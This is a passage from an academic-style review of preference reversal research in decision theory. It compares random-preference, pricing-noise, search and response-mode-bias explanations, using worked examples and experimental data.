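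Another of Braga's examples produces the usual imbalance. Three equally likely orderings value the safe bet and the long shot at £3 and £2, at £5 and £4, and at £1 and £6. The safe bet is worth more in two of the three, so *g* is 2/3. It has the higher price in only three of the nine combinations of prices, so *h* is 1/3. With independent draws, standard reversals occur with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and nonstandard ones with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

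If everyone has the same *g* and *h*, the four cells are the same as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model when everyone prefers the long shot, with *r* = *g* and *s* = *h*. Their model lets the two error rates vary independently, but expected utility limits how far apart *g* and *h* can be.

The Spanish experiment that Loomes and colleagues ran in 2008 suggests that the difference between one draw and two is real. They asked 274 students for each choice and each certainty equivalent six times over two sessions. In one pair, the first lottery offered an 80% chance of €22 and otherwise nothing, and the second offered an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise €8. Both have an expected value of €17.60, and every risk-averse utility function favors the second. Students chose the first in only 55 of 1,644 choices, or 3.3%. Yet when the experimenters compared each of a student's six certainty equivalents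 for the first lottery with each of the six for the second, the one for the first lottery was higher in 41.4% of comparisons.

This is unsurprising under random preference. A student would choose the second lottery with almost any attitude to risk, but could still price the first higher if they happened to be bold when pricing it and cautious when pricing the second. If the noise were instead in the value of each lottery, the choices should have been about as mixed as the price rankings.

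The experiment also asked for probability equivalents, the chance of winning €120 that a student found as good as a given lottery. Certainty equivalents varied more for a risky lottery (a 25% chance of €84) than for a safer one (an 80% chance of €22), with average standard deviations of €4.43 and €2.51. Probability equivalents varied less for the risky lottery (3.3 percentage points) than for the safer one (7.3). If the amount of noise depended only on the lottery, the riskier one should have been noisier in both tasks. Shifting attitudes to risk predict this difference between the tasks, because a student who becomes more willing to take risks puts a higher cash value on the risky lottery but also values the €120 gamble more.

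### How far apart *g* and *h* can be

For a person whose orderings all obey expected utility, Braga proves that

*g*²/2 < *h* < 1 − (1 − *g*)²/2,

if prices can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Someone who chooses the safe bet half the time can therefore price it higher as rarely as 12.5% of the time or as often as 87.5%. At the lower limit, she makes a standard reversal 44% of the time and a nonstandard one 6% of the time.

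To approach the lower limit, suppose that under every ordering that favors the long shot (total probability 1 − *g*), the safe bet is worth nothing and the long shot is worth at least the safe bet's top prize. The safe bet can then get the higher price only if both pricing draws come from the orderings that favor it, which happens with probability *g*². Suppose also that under each of those orderings the safe bet is worth a penny more than the long shot, and that the values are spread evenly across the orderings from zero to the safe bet's top prize. Each of two independent draws is then about equally likely to give the higher price, so *h* is close to *g*²/2. Exchanging the roles of the two bets gives the upper limit.

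The limit is a little less extreme when prices are coarser. In Braga's example of an 81% chance of £5 and a 19% chance of £18, priced in whole pounds, the minimum is 0.6*g*², or 15% when *g* is one half.

These limits are much wider than most people would expect, but reaching them requires very odd preferences. At the lower limit, someone who chooses the safe bet half the time would consider an 81% chance of £5 worthless in half her states of mind. In the rest, she might value it at anything up to £5, but always at a penny more than the long shot. The three-ordering example has the same weakness, because few people would price a very safe bet at £1, £3 or £5 with equal probability.

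The limit on strong reversals is tighter. Any ordering that values the long shot above the safe bet's top prize must also prefer the long shot, so these orderings have total probability at most 1 − *g*. A strong reversal also requires choosing the safe bet, which has probability *g*, so the probability of a strong reversal is at most *g*(1 − *g*), which is at most one quarter. With independent draws, three strong reversals in three rounds, like those of the roulette player whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed, would have a probability of at most 1/64. However, they did not pick him at random.

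### Simulations with power utility

Braga simulated people with less peculiar preferences, whose utility for winning *y* is *y*^*a*. A bet that pays *y* with probability *p* then has a certainty equivalent of *p*^(1/*a*) × *y*. A person is risk-averse when *a* is below 1 and risk-seeking when it is above 1. Braga drew a new value of *a* for each decision from a truncated normal distribution.

For the £5 and £18 bets, the person prefers the safe bet when *a* is below about 1.13. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 1 or 1.3:

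| | Safe bet (81% chance of £5) | Long shot (19% chance of £18) |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 1** | £4.05 | £3.42 |
| ***a* = 1.3** | £4.25 | £5.02 |

She chooses the safe bet half the time. Her price for it barely depends on her mood, so which bet she prices higher depends entirely on the value of *a* she draws for the long shot. She also prices the safe bet higher half the time, and *g* equals *h*. If the safe bet were a sure sum, *g* and *h* would always be equal, because a change in her attitude to risk could not affect the value of a sure sum.

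Braga repeated the exercise for many distributions of *a*, using pairs of bets from the best-known preference reversal experiments. The difference between *g* and *h* was always below 20 percentage points, and below 10 whenever *g* was less than 0.75. For the £5 and £18 bets, it reached 10 points only with implausibly wide distributions. In one of them, a person who chose the safe bet half the time would be roughly equally likely to price the long shot at any amount from 50p to £6.40.

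The simulated differences also appear at the wrong values of *g*. People who rarely choose the safe bet price it higher slightly more often than they choose it, and people who nearly always choose it price it higher slightly less often. Near *g* = 0.5, where most real experiments lie, the two probabilities are almost equal.

Braga offers no proof for utility functions other than power utility. He suspects that *g* and *h* will stay close whenever the safe bet's price varies little compared with the long shot's and the two prices rise and fall together. Both conditions seem reasonable for ordinary preference reversal bets.

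### Fits to the classic data

When Braga fitted random preference to real experiments, he let people differ in how often they favor the safe bet. The model has three parameters: the average of *g*, the average of *h* and the covariance between them. A positive covariance means that people who choose the safe bet more often also tend to price it above the other bet more often. This covariance lowers the rates of both kinds of reversal by the same amount, so the difference between the rates is still the average of *g* minus the average of *h*.

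Like the error model, this one has enough parameters to match many datasets exactly. Braga therefore added the requirement that people price the safe bet higher at least *k* times as often as they choose it. He then found the smallest *k* at which he could reject the model. The last two columns of the table give these values at two significance levels.

| Data | Choose safe bet | Price safe bet higher | Ratio of prices to choices | *k* for rejection at 10% | *k* for rejection at 1% |
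|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 51.0% | 11.6% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real stakes | 57.1% | 29.8% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grether and Plott, flat payment | 49.0% | 25.7% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Grether and Plott, real stakes | 36.3% | 18.3% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last-price auction | 54.7% | 27.9% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

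In the first experiment, even the most extreme preferences cannot quite match the data. If people choose the safe bet 51% of the time, the model implies that they price it higher at least 13% of the time, but they did so 11.6% of the time. This gap is too small for the test to reject the unrestricted model. The test does reject the model at the 1% level once *k* is 0.5, a value that guarantees some set of preferences could produce the fitted averages, however much people differ. A 1990 dataset from Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, also without real incentives, gives a similar result, and there the test rejects the model at *k* = 0.37 and 0.39.

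The other four datasets have ratios just above one half. The model can reproduce all of them exactly, but only with the kind of preferences that the simulations make implausible. A gap of less than 10 points at *g* = 0.5 means a ratio above 0.8, and a test with *k* set to 0.8 would reject the model for every dataset in the table at the 5% level or better. Only the second-price auction is not a problem for the model, with averages of 0.59 for *g* and 0.58 for *h*, but reversals there were already balanced.

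Braga concludes that there is no evidence so far that random expected utility explains preference reversals. He is right not to put it more strongly, because the conclusion depends on which collections of preferences count as reasonable, and economists have no accepted theory of that. Rejection also requires a slightly higher *k* for Grether and Plott's paid group than for their unpaid group. This agrees with Berg and colleagues' finding that incentives bring behavior closer to stable preferences with noise, but the difference is small and Braga gives it little weight.

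Both the bounds and the simulations assume that a person draws from the same collection of preferences, with the same probabilities, in both tasks. Loomes and colleagues mention that pricing might lead people to draw more often from their risk-seeking preferences. This could produce a large excess of standard reversals and explain why most pairs in their experiment still showed one when they compared each person's median price with the majority of her choices. But such a shift would be a response-mode bias, because people would price long shots systematically higher than their choices imply, even though the draws would still be random.

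## Pricing noise that depends on the range of prizes

Several researchers think much of the excess of standard reversals comes from the difference in the bets' top prizes. They think people are unsure what any bet is worth, and that a large top prize leaves more room for high answers than a small one when people have to name a price. For example, someone could ask $10 for a bet that might pay $16 without noticing anything wrong, but nobody would ask $10 for a bet that pays at most $4.

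### Room above and room below

MacCrimmon and Smith made this argument in an unpublished 1986 paper. Butler and Loomes explain in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness* that, on this view, a person can use dominance to rule out any price above a bet's top prize or below its lowest. The remaining range contains an "imprecision interval", where she cannot say for certain whether she prefers the bet or the money. Her stated price may come from anywhere in that interval.

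Suppose a safe bet offers a 70% chance of $24 and a long shot offers a 25% chance of $80, with nothing otherwise. The safe bet has an expected value of $16.80, so a price within the range of prizes can be at most $7.20 too high but up to $16.80 too low. The long shot has an expected value of $20, so its price can be up to $60 too high but at most $20 too low. If imprecise prices tend to err toward the side with more room, prices for the safe bet will err downward and prices for the long shot upward, and both tendencies produce standard reversals.

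MacCrimmon and Smith also saw that the pattern should flip if people answer in probabilities instead of prices. Loomes and Pogrebna illustrate this with a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. For each bet, a person states the chance of winning £60 that she would find just as good, known as the bet's probability equivalent. Without violating dominance, she can answer up to 70% for the safe bet but only up to 30% for the long shot. The safe bet therefore has more room for high answers, so nonstandard reversals should outnumber standard ones.

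*Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (Butler and Loomes, 2007) reported both patterns, using the $24 and $80 bets in Australian dollars. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) gives the rates. With certainty equivalents, 50.2% of comparisons were standard reversals and 0.8% were nonstandard. With probability equivalents, 5.2% were standard and 18.0% were nonstandard. But when Collins and James elicited probability equivalents for a wider set of bets, the two kinds of reversal were about equally common overall.

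The argument accounts for the flip, although people might also produce it by giving more weight to prizes when they answer in money and to odds when they answer in probabilities. The sizes of the two imbalances are harder to explain. The permissible range for the long shot's price is 3.3 times as wide as the safe bet's, and the range for the safe bet's probability equivalent is 2.8 times as wide as the long shot's. Yet the imbalance was 49 percentage points with prices and only 13 with probabilities. Something about money prices besides the width of their permissible ranges seems to matter.

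### Blavatskyy's model

Blavatskyy's 2009 model specifies how likely each price in the interval is, which MacCrimmon and Smith had not done. It derives the distribution of prices from the person's choices.

It begins with a rule for choosing between two lotteries A and B. Take the best lottery that is no better than either of them in any respect, roughly the part that they have in common. Let *a* be the expected utility that A adds to this common part, and *b* the expected utility that B adds. The person chooses A with probability

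φ(*a*) / [φ(*a*) + φ(*b*)],

where φ is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. If A dominates B, the common part is B itself, so *b* is zero and the person always chooses A. The model therefore allows plenty of inconsistency between close alternatives but none where one option is plainly better.

The next step turns choices into prices by the rule that Blavatskyy kept in *Stronger Utility*. The decision maker states a price of at most $*x* as often as she would choose a sure $*x* over the bet. She acts as if she compared the bet with every possible sum, built a distribution from the results, and drew one price from it. She would never turn down a sure sum equal to the bet's top prize, so she never states a price above it.

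An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are each worth $8 on average. The two bets share a 20% chance of $10, worth $2, and each adds $6 to that. If utility and φ are both linear, the person chooses each bet half the time.

To price the safe bet, she compares it with a sure $*x*. Their common part is an 80% chance of $*x*, worth 0.8*x*. The sure sum adds 0.2*x* to this and the bet adds 8 − 0.8*x*, so for *x* up to $10,

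Pr(price of the safe bet is at most *x*) = 0.2*x* / (8 − 0.6*x*).

The same steps for the long shot give 0.8*x* / (8 + 0.6*x*), for *x* up to $40.

| | Safe bet (80% chance of $10) | Long shot (20% chance of $40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible prices** | $0 to $10 | $0 to $40 |
| **Median price** | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| **Mean price** | $7.17 | $11.31 |
| **Chance of a price above $10** | 0% | 43% |

Half of the prices for each bet are below $8, but the other half are between $8 and $10 for the safe bet and between $8 and $40 for the long shot. If she draws the two prices independently, the long shot gets the higher one 55% of the time. Standard reversals then make up 27.5% of comparisons and nonstandard ones 22.5%. Probability equivalents produce the opposite asymmetry, as MacCrimmon and Smith predicted. With a reference prize of $80, standard reversals make up 22.7% of comparisons and nonstandard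 ones 27.3%.

The model produces surprisingly many strong reversals. Under it, a person chooses the safe bet half the time and prices the long shot above $10 in 43% of cases, so 21% of all comparisons are strong reversals. These make up more than three quarters of the standard reversals. The person never violates dominance in any single choice, even though a strong reversal seems to be a bad violation of it.

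This kind of noise is much worse at producing the imbalance. Changing the odds and prizes while keeping the bets equal in value never raises the gap much above the 5 points in this example. More noise widens the gap, but not enough. In the extreme case, every choice between a bet and a sum within its range is a coin toss, so a person's prices pile up near zero and near the top prize. The long shot then gets the higher price 62.5% of the time, a gap of 12.5 points. The smallest gap in the classic experiments was 14.4 points, and nonstandard reversals were much rarer there than they are here. When Collins and James fitted the model to individual participants, it likewise predicted far too many nonstandard reversals for ordinary prices.

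### Spread, skew and a shifted median

The claim that long shots are noisier to price can mean that their prices vary more, that the errors in those prices are lopsided, or that the typical price is wrong.

Greater spread alone cannot explain why people who usually choose the safe bet usually price the long shot higher. If the standard deviation of the pricing error is *τ*ₚ for the safe bet and *τ*ₗ for the long shot, the earlier formula for a safe bet worth *d* more than the long shot becomes

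Pr(safe bet priced higher) = Φ(*d* / √(*τ*ₚ² + *τ*ₗ²)).

With *d* at $1 and both standard deviations at 50 cents, the person orders the prices wrongly 8% of the time. If the standard deviation for the long shot rises to $3, this rises to 37%. More noise brings the probability of an error closer to one half, but it stays below one half as long as *d* is positive.

Unequal spread can look like a bias if an experimenter compares the bets with only one sure sum. Loomes and Pogrebna describe two bets with the same choice-implied value, where choices involving the long shot are more variable. Against a sum somewhat above that value, people pick the long shot 27% of the time but the safe bet only 7%. If they choose between the two bets at random, 12.6% will pick the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only 2.6% will make the opposite cycle.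 With symmetric noise, a sum equally far below the choice-implied value would swap the rates of the two cycles.

Blavatskyy's model adds skewed noise. In the worked example, this noise raises the long shot's mean price to $11.31 but leaves its median at $8. When the bets are close in value, the noise can shift the price comparison toward the long shot. If the long shot's chance of winning falls from 20% to 17%, its value drops to $6.80, and the person chooses the safe bet 55% of the time but is about equally likely to price either bet higher. The noise cannot raise the median price above the value implied by choices, because the model defines the two as the same sum. Someone whose median price for a long shot is well above the sum at which she starts to choose the money does not fit this model, however noisy her answers are.

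When noise skews prices upward, the mean of even a hundred prices is still too high. A persistent difference between average prices and choices therefore does not by itself refute a noise account, and the median price is a fairer test than the mean.

Careless pricing can put a bet's mean price far from its median. Braga's inattentive participant picks a price at random between zero and the top prize for a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32, so she prices the long shot higher 87.5% of the time. Her median prices are half the prizes, £4 and £16, so noise does move the median in this case. But if she truly valued the safe bet at £7.50 and the long shot at £6, and only one price in five were random, her median prices would match her true values. Her mean prices would be £6.80 for the safe bet and £8.00 for the long shot, which is the wrong order.

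By Braga's formula, she puts the prices in the wrong order 28% of the time. Someone who values the long shot at £9 instead, and lapses equally often, misorders them only 4% of the time. If the population is split evenly between these two types, and one choice in five is also random, standard reversals make up 17% of comparisons and nonstandard ones 6%. This imbalance is more realistic than the one Blavatskyy's model gives, and it arises even though everyone's typical answer is correct.

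The assumed lapse rate is a problem. If one choice in five were random, people would pick a plainly dominated option 10% of the time, whereas Loomes and Pogrebna put the usual figure at 1–2%. Pricing may well be harder, but then the explanation works only if people lapse much more often when pricing than when choosing. Braga, however, expects most pricing errors to be small deviations from the true value.

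### Searching for a price

Noise can also move the median price when people are not careless, depending on how they arrive at a price. Blavatskyy and Köhler (2009), in *Range effects and lottery pricing*, asked 60 students in Zürich to price 15 lotteries twice each. One version of the selling procedure allowed any price from zero to the top prize, while the other restricted prices to a narrower interval centered on the expected value. For a 10% chance of 70 Swiss francs, the wide range was 0 to 70 francs and the narrow range was 0 to 14.

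An expected utility maximizer with a stable value for the lottery would give the same price in both versions, unless her value was above 14 francs, the maximum allowed in the narrow version, in which case she would give 14 there. In the wide version, 35 of the 60 students asked for 14 francs or more, at least twice the expected value, but only 12 gave the maximum in the narrow version. Of the 34 students whose answers didn't fit the prediction, 29 gave a lower price in the narrow version than their wide-version answer implied, and 5 gave a higher one.

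Prices for lotteries with good odds moved the other way. For an 89% chance of 40 francs, the narrow range began at 31.20 francs. With that range, 30 students gave a higher price than their wide-range answer implied, and 7 gave a lower one. The wide range used in most preference reversal experiments therefore seems to raise prices for lotteries with poor odds and lower them for those with good odds.

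Blavatskyy and Köhler checked whether students were merely reluctant to name the end of a range. Counting prices close to the limit as well as at it reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. The answers were also very noisy. Two lotteries had even odds, so their narrow and wide ranges were identical, yet only 10 students gave each the same price both times.

Their explanation is that a person prices a bet by searching for a sum equal to it in value. She picks a starting sum at random from the allowed range and compares it with the bet. She lowers the sum by a fixed step if she prefers the money and raises it by the same step if she prefers the bet. She stops when her preference switches and states the midpoint of the last two sums. Her preference is drawn anew for each comparison, as in the random preference model.

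Her starting point matters because her preferences vary; if they did not, she would end up near the same price wherever she began. For the 70-franc lottery, suppose she starts at 40 francs and moves in steps of 7. At each of 40, 33, 26, 19 and 12 francs, she has an 85% chance of preferring the money. To get below 12 francs, she must prefer the money five times in a row, which happens only 44% of the time. In the other 56% of searches, she stops at more than 15 francs, even though she would usually take 12 francs over the lottery if offered the choice.

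The search for a price tends to stop too high for a long shot, because most starting points in the wide range lie above the expected value, and too low for a safe bet, because most lie below it. Noise that favors neither bet in a single comparison can therefore raise the long shot's median price and lower the safe bet's, which produces standard reversals.

When Blavatskyy and Köhler used each student's wide-range prices to predict the narrow-range ones, the search model had smaller squared errors than rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people distort probabilities, for 39 of the 60 students. However, the fitted search model still requires a strong taste for risk. The median student in their estimates has an average utility function close to *y*^1.86, which values a 10% chance of 70 francs at about 20 francs. So even in this model, search accounts for only part of the high prices.

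Range effects also appear outside the selling procedure. Butler and Loomes describe a 2007 experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which people ranked lotteries together with sure sums. The experimenters inferred values for two of the lotteries that were about 50% higher when most of the other lotteries were worse than when most were better, although the sure sums were the same. This result makes it harder to attribute range effects to one pricing mechanism, but it suggests that choices and rankings can be sensitive to context too.

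### When noise pulls toward a default

Cognitive-imprecision models give another reason for noise to move the typical answer. A person gets only a noisy impression *s* of some true quantity *θ*, such as a probability or a value. Because she cannot fully trust it, she combines it with a default *m*, the answer she would have given without looking closely. If *θ* is normally distributed around *m* with variance *ν*², and the impression contains normal noise with variance *σ*², her best estimate is

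*ws* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *w* = *ν*² / (*ν*² + *σ*²).

Her average answer is then *wθ* + (1 − *w*)*m*. The noise in her impression averages out, but the pull toward the default remains as long as there is any noise.

Suppose the person prices the $10 and $40 bets by judging each price as a fraction of the top prize, with a default of one half and *w* equal to 0.75. The correct fractions are 0.8 for the safe bet and 0.2 for the long shot. Her typical answers are 0.725 and 0.275, or $7.25 and $11.00. She values the two bets equally, but her median price for the long shot is well above her median price for the safe bet.

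This explains high prices for long shots but not yet preference reversals. If it is the odds that she perceives imprecisely, she should use the same 0.725 and 0.275 when she chooses, and she would choose the long shot. A reversal requires the pull toward the default to be weaker in choices, or the default to be something that only pricing brings to mind, such as the middle of the range of possible prices. Bayrak and Hey's *Expected Utility Theory with Imprecise Probability Perception* offers imprecise perception of probabilities as an explanation of preference reversals, and any model of this kind has to make the imprecision affect choices and prices differently.

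The pull is still an error in the sense that the person has one core preference and would report it accurately if she could perceive and compare without noise. But if the pull affects prices and not choices, it is also a response-mode bias, because averaging her prices does not remove it. Anyone who fits a model with noise centered on the true value will mistake the pull for preference.

The explanation makes predictions that a fixed bias toward large prizes does not. The gap between prices and choices should shrink when people become more certain of their answers, and it should change when the range or the default changes, even if people still answer in money. The Zürich experiment supports the prediction about the range. It is less clear that uncertainty causes the gap, since people might instead start from the top prize and adjust too little, without their answers being especially noisy.

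Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, measured uncertainty more directly, using the 24 and 80 bets in Chinese yuan. For each of a series of sure sums, participants could pay 0.10 yuan to choose between the bet and the money, or let a computer pick at random for free. When they let the computer pick, they had no preference worth paying 0.10 yuan for. Participants also chose between the two bets nine times. The researchers then simulated the experiment a million times using the estimated choice probabilities.

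Most participants did randomize, and the estimates suggest that they were less certain about the long shot, as MacCrimmon and Smith would expect. But a single pattern of randomness for both tasks produced too few reversals and too little imbalance. The simulations matched the data only when Shi and colleagues estimated one probability of favoring the safe bet from the repeated choices and another from the ranges of sums. The match in the imbalance is partly arithmetic, because the gap between the two reversal rates always equals the difference between those probabilities. The ranges themselves are more informative. The sums that participants were unsure about favored the long shot more than their choices did, and extra spread around a common value would not produce that difference.

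## The rival view: choosing and pricing evaluate lotteries differently

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose, as an alternative to the error account, that people weigh odds and prizes differently when choosing than when pricing. If so, even someone whose answers never varied could make standard reversals.

### Anchoring, compatibility and prominence

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the odds, but not far enough. Psychologists call this anchoring with insufficient adjustment. Suppose again that a person can have an 80% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $40, and that each is worth $8 to her. If she adjusts 90% of the way from the prize to $8, she prices the safe bet at $8.20 and the long shot at $11.20. She falls short by the same proportion both times, but she overprices the long shot by more because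 its prize is $32 above its value, compared with $2 for the safe bet. Anchoring therefore raises both prices, whereas MacCrimmon and Smith's argument about the room for error implies that safe bets are priced too low.

Scale compatibility, which Tversky and colleagues proposed in 1988, holds that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. They would give extra weight to the prize when answering in dollars and to the odds when answering in probabilities. This explanation doesn't require a starting point, and it would explain why reversals change direction when people state probability equivalents.

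The same psychologists also proposed the prominence hypothesis, that people give extra weight to the more important attribute when they choose. For these bets, that attribute is probably the chance of winning anything. Collins and James describe an extreme version, in which people consider the odds first and the money only afterwards. They suggest that drawing lotteries as pie charts may encourage this. Prominence and compatibility can operate together. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals: Time and Again*, note that Cubitt, Munro and Starmer tested several such hypotheses in 2004, rejected each one on its own and favored a combination.

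### A weight on prizes that depends on the task

All three mechanisms make prizes count for more in prices than in choices. To express this, let *w* be the weight on the prize and 1 − *w* the weight on the odds. Suppose a person scores a bet that pays *x* with probability *p* as

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln *p*.

A sure sum has a probability of 1, so the sum with the same score as the bet is

*x* × *p*^((1 − *w*)/*w*).

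When *w* is 0.5, this is the expected value. Now suppose *w* is slightly lower in choosing and slightly higher in pricing:

| | Safe bet (80% chance of $10) | Long shot (20% chance of $40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Value when choosing, *w* = 0.45** | $7.61 | $5.59 |
| **Value when pricing, *w* = 0.55** | $8.33 | $10.72 |

She chooses the safe bet and prices the long shot above $10, which is a strong reversal. Without randomness, she would do the same every time. With a little noise in both tasks, standard reversals would still be common and nonstandard ones rare, a pattern that was hard to produce with the noise models.

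This is the same formula as the one for power utility in Braga's simulations, with *a* equal to *w*/(1 − *w*). Raising *w* from 0.45 to 0.55 has the same effect as raising *a* from 0.82 to 1.22, which changes a person from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Answers to simple bets like these therefore cannot show whether pricing draws attention to the prize or, as Loomes and colleagues suggested it might, makes people bolder.

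They also cannot show which task distorts people's values. If prominence lowers *w* in choices, it also lowers *w* in choices between a bet and a sure sum. The value these choices imply for the long shot will then be too low, so an accurate price will look too high.

### Constructed values and biased readings

In the weaker version of the rival view, the person still has a core preference, with a weight of her own, perhaps the 0.45, and pricing shifts that weight. An economist who knew the size of the shift could correct her prices. In the stronger version, she has no weight of her own. She works out a value only when someone asks for one, and the question influences how she does it, so there is no underlying value to correct her prices toward.

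The two versions imply different patterns across people. If pricing shifted everyone's weight by about the same amount, the people who are most cautious when choosing should also be among the most cautious when pricing. Collins and James estimated attitudes to risk separately for each task and found no correlation between them, although the noisiness of people's answers did correlate across tasks. The lack of correlation in risk attitudes favors construction, or at least biases that vary a lot from person to person, but it is not conclusive because noisy estimates weaken any correlation.

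If choosing creates a preference, prices that people set afterwards should agree with their choices better than prices they set before. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had students price each bet before and after choosing. In their first experiment, nonstandard reversals were less frequent with the later prices, although in one of the two groups this held only after the researchers excluded four extreme cases. Standard reversals did not become significantly less frequent, and in a second experiment neither kind became significantly less frequent. Choosing may have changed the students' preferences, but they still priced long shots too high to match their choices.

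*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* proposes that a question about money makes people think of standards outside the experiment, such as the market price of similar goods. If so, the other options available should affect prices less than choices. But a 20% chance of $40 has no familiar market price, and the range effects that Blavatskyy and Köhler found suggest that in such cases people rely on the numbers in the task.

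### A noisy search from a starting value

In Johnson and Busemeyer's 2005 model, noise can itself produce a response-mode bias. The model builds on decision field theory, an account of choice that Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, someone comparing two options thinks about one possible outcome and then another. Her attention moves at random but returns more often to the likelier outcomes, and her preference drifts back and forth until it is strong enough for her to decide.

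In Johnson and Busemeyer's model, a person prices a bet by comparing it with a candidate sum of money, in the same way that she compares options when choosing. If she comes to prefer the bet, she raises the sum, and if she comes to prefer the money, she lowers it. If she feels indifferent, she states that sum as her price. Her utilities are the same as in choosing, but pricing also requires a starting sum. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, Johnson and Busemeyer assumed that people start from higher sums for long shots than for safe bets.

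Suppose the $40 bet is worth $8 to her, and she starts at $20 and moves in steps of $4. Her chance of feeling indifferent and stopping is 10% at $20, 20% at $16 and 40% at $12. Otherwise she prefers the money and moves down. She states $20 in 10% of searches, $16 in 18% and $12 in 29%, and reaches $8 in only 43%. Her median price is $12, although she would usually take a sure $12 over the bet. Suppose the $10 bet is also worth $8 to her, but she starts at $5 and moves up in steps of $1, with the same chances of stopping at $5, $6 and $7. Her median price for this bet is $7, which is $5 less than for the $40 bet.

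If she could recognize indifference without error, she would stop at $8 wherever she began. Noise can make her stop early, which leaves the price too high if she started above $8 and too low if she started below it. Averaging many of her prices would not remove the gap. Blavatskyy and Köhler's search works similarly, but it starts at a random value in the permitted range and ends when her preference switches. Loomes and Pogrebna found correlations in people's repeated answers that are evidence against Johnson and Busemeyer's version, but a different search model could still combine noise and bias in this way.

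### How long people take to choose

People take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this fact to look for noise and overpricing separately. In their model, choices follow a person's true values, and a price is the true value plus a random error. For long shots, the error averages *K* above zero. Setting *K* to zero removes the overpricing and leaves only noise.

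If noise alone causes reversals, the choices involved should be slow, because a pricing error is more likely to swap two bets when their values are close, and close choices take longer. Slow choices are weaker evidence for noise than they may seem, because a fixed markup on long shots, with no noise at all, would also overturn only weak preferences for the safe bet, making the choices in standard reversals slow too. But a fixed markup could not produce nonstandard reversals.

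If people add a markup to long shots, someone who chooses the long shot will also price it higher, even when the choice was close. Someone who chooses the safe bet is likely to price it higher only if they preferred it by enough to outweigh the markup. When choices and prices agree, then, choices of the safe bet should be mostly easy and quick, and choices of the long shot should take longer. In the noise-only version, the two should take equally long.

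In the first experiment, 141 students priced 40 lotteries, chose between them in pairs and priced them again. With other influences held constant, consistent choices of the long shot took students 13–17% longer than consistent choices of the safe bet. Choices in standard reversals took 8–12% longer than consistent choices of the safe bet in three of the four comparisons, with no clear difference in the fourth. Nonstandard reversals were slower in the group whose payment depended on the order of their prices, but not in the group that used the selling procedure.

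Noise alone does not predict the 13–17%, but there is another possible explanation for it. The model assumes that people are equally likely to prefer either bet, but these students chose the safe bet about two thirds of the time. If most people like safe bets, someone who chooses a long shot is probably close to indifferent, so she will take longer to choose even if nobody overprices anything.

The second experiment partly answers this objection. It used 215 students, some of whom ranked the lotteries in groups of six instead of pricing them. Those who ranked chose the safe bet just as often, but their consistent choices of the long shot were only weakly slower when consistency was judged by the earlier rankings, and not detectably slower when it was judged by the later ones. Choices in reversals were still slow, as the random-error explanation predicts.

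The ranking groups also differed in how quickly they chose. The median choice took 13.4 seconds among students who had priced the bets, 12.5 seconds among those who had ranked them by the lowest price they would accept, and 9.6 seconds among those who had ranked them by how much they wanted to play them. All three groups faced the same choice task, and noise in prices doesn't explain these differences. Practice at comparing lotteries doesn't explain them either, since both ranking groups had it. Thinking about prices seems to have affected how the students chose, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest a conflict between two decision processes.

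### Rankings instead of prices

When students ranked the bets, nonstandard reversals also became more frequent than standard ones, relative to the number of times students chose each bet. This happened even among students who ranked by selling price but never wrote a price down, which suggests that naming a sum of money affects the direction of reversals more than thinking about selling does.

Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, found the same change of direction in another experiment. They randomly assigned 59 students either to price 120 lotteries or to rank them in groups of six, and then had everyone choose one lottery from each of 60 pairs.

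| | Chose the long shot | Valued the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Pricing group** | 29% | 69% |
| **Ranking group** | 33% | 25% |

Independent mistakes cannot produce the first row, because they never reverse a majority. Noise could reverse one only if it raised the prices of long shots in particular.

The second row is less of a problem. The students' rankings contradicted 46% of their choices of the long shot and 9% of their choices of the safe bet, but these reversals made up only about 13% and 5% of all comparisons. The earlier formula for independent mistakes gives a surplus of nonstandard reversals whenever most people prefer the safe bet and make more mistakes in choosing than in ranking. A higher error rate in choosing seems plausible here, since students fixated on each lottery about 19 times when ranking it and 7 times when choosing.

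Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2020), in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals*, develop this idea into a model. In their model, noisy choice and risk aversion are enough to produce the nonstandard surplus without any bias, whereas the usual pattern also requires people to overprice long shots. To test it, they estimated each person's utility from a separate set of choices and compared the implied values with the person's prices. If symmetric noise explained everything, prices should match those values on average for both kinds of bet. They found an upward bias only for long shots, which they estimated at 293%. In their 2021 revision, they report five experiments and still find the bias only in long shots.

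The size of the bias depends on how well the estimated utilities describe people, but the utilities would have to be very wrong to explain a figure like that. In this account, which is a compromise between the two sides, noise explains why reversals occur and which way they go in rankings, and bias explains why most reversals are standard with prices.

### Where people look

If anchoring or compatibility affects pricing, people should look more at the prize when they have to name a price. Noise alone gives no reason to expect their gaze to depend on whether they answer in money. In the 2021 experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed each lottery's prize and probability in separate boxes and tracked the students' eyes. One group evaluated the lotteries by pricing them and the other by ranking them. When choosing, both groups looked more often at the probabilities than at the prizes. When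 evaluating, the ranking group averaged 0.73 looks at the prize for every look at the probability, while the pricing group averaged 1.42.

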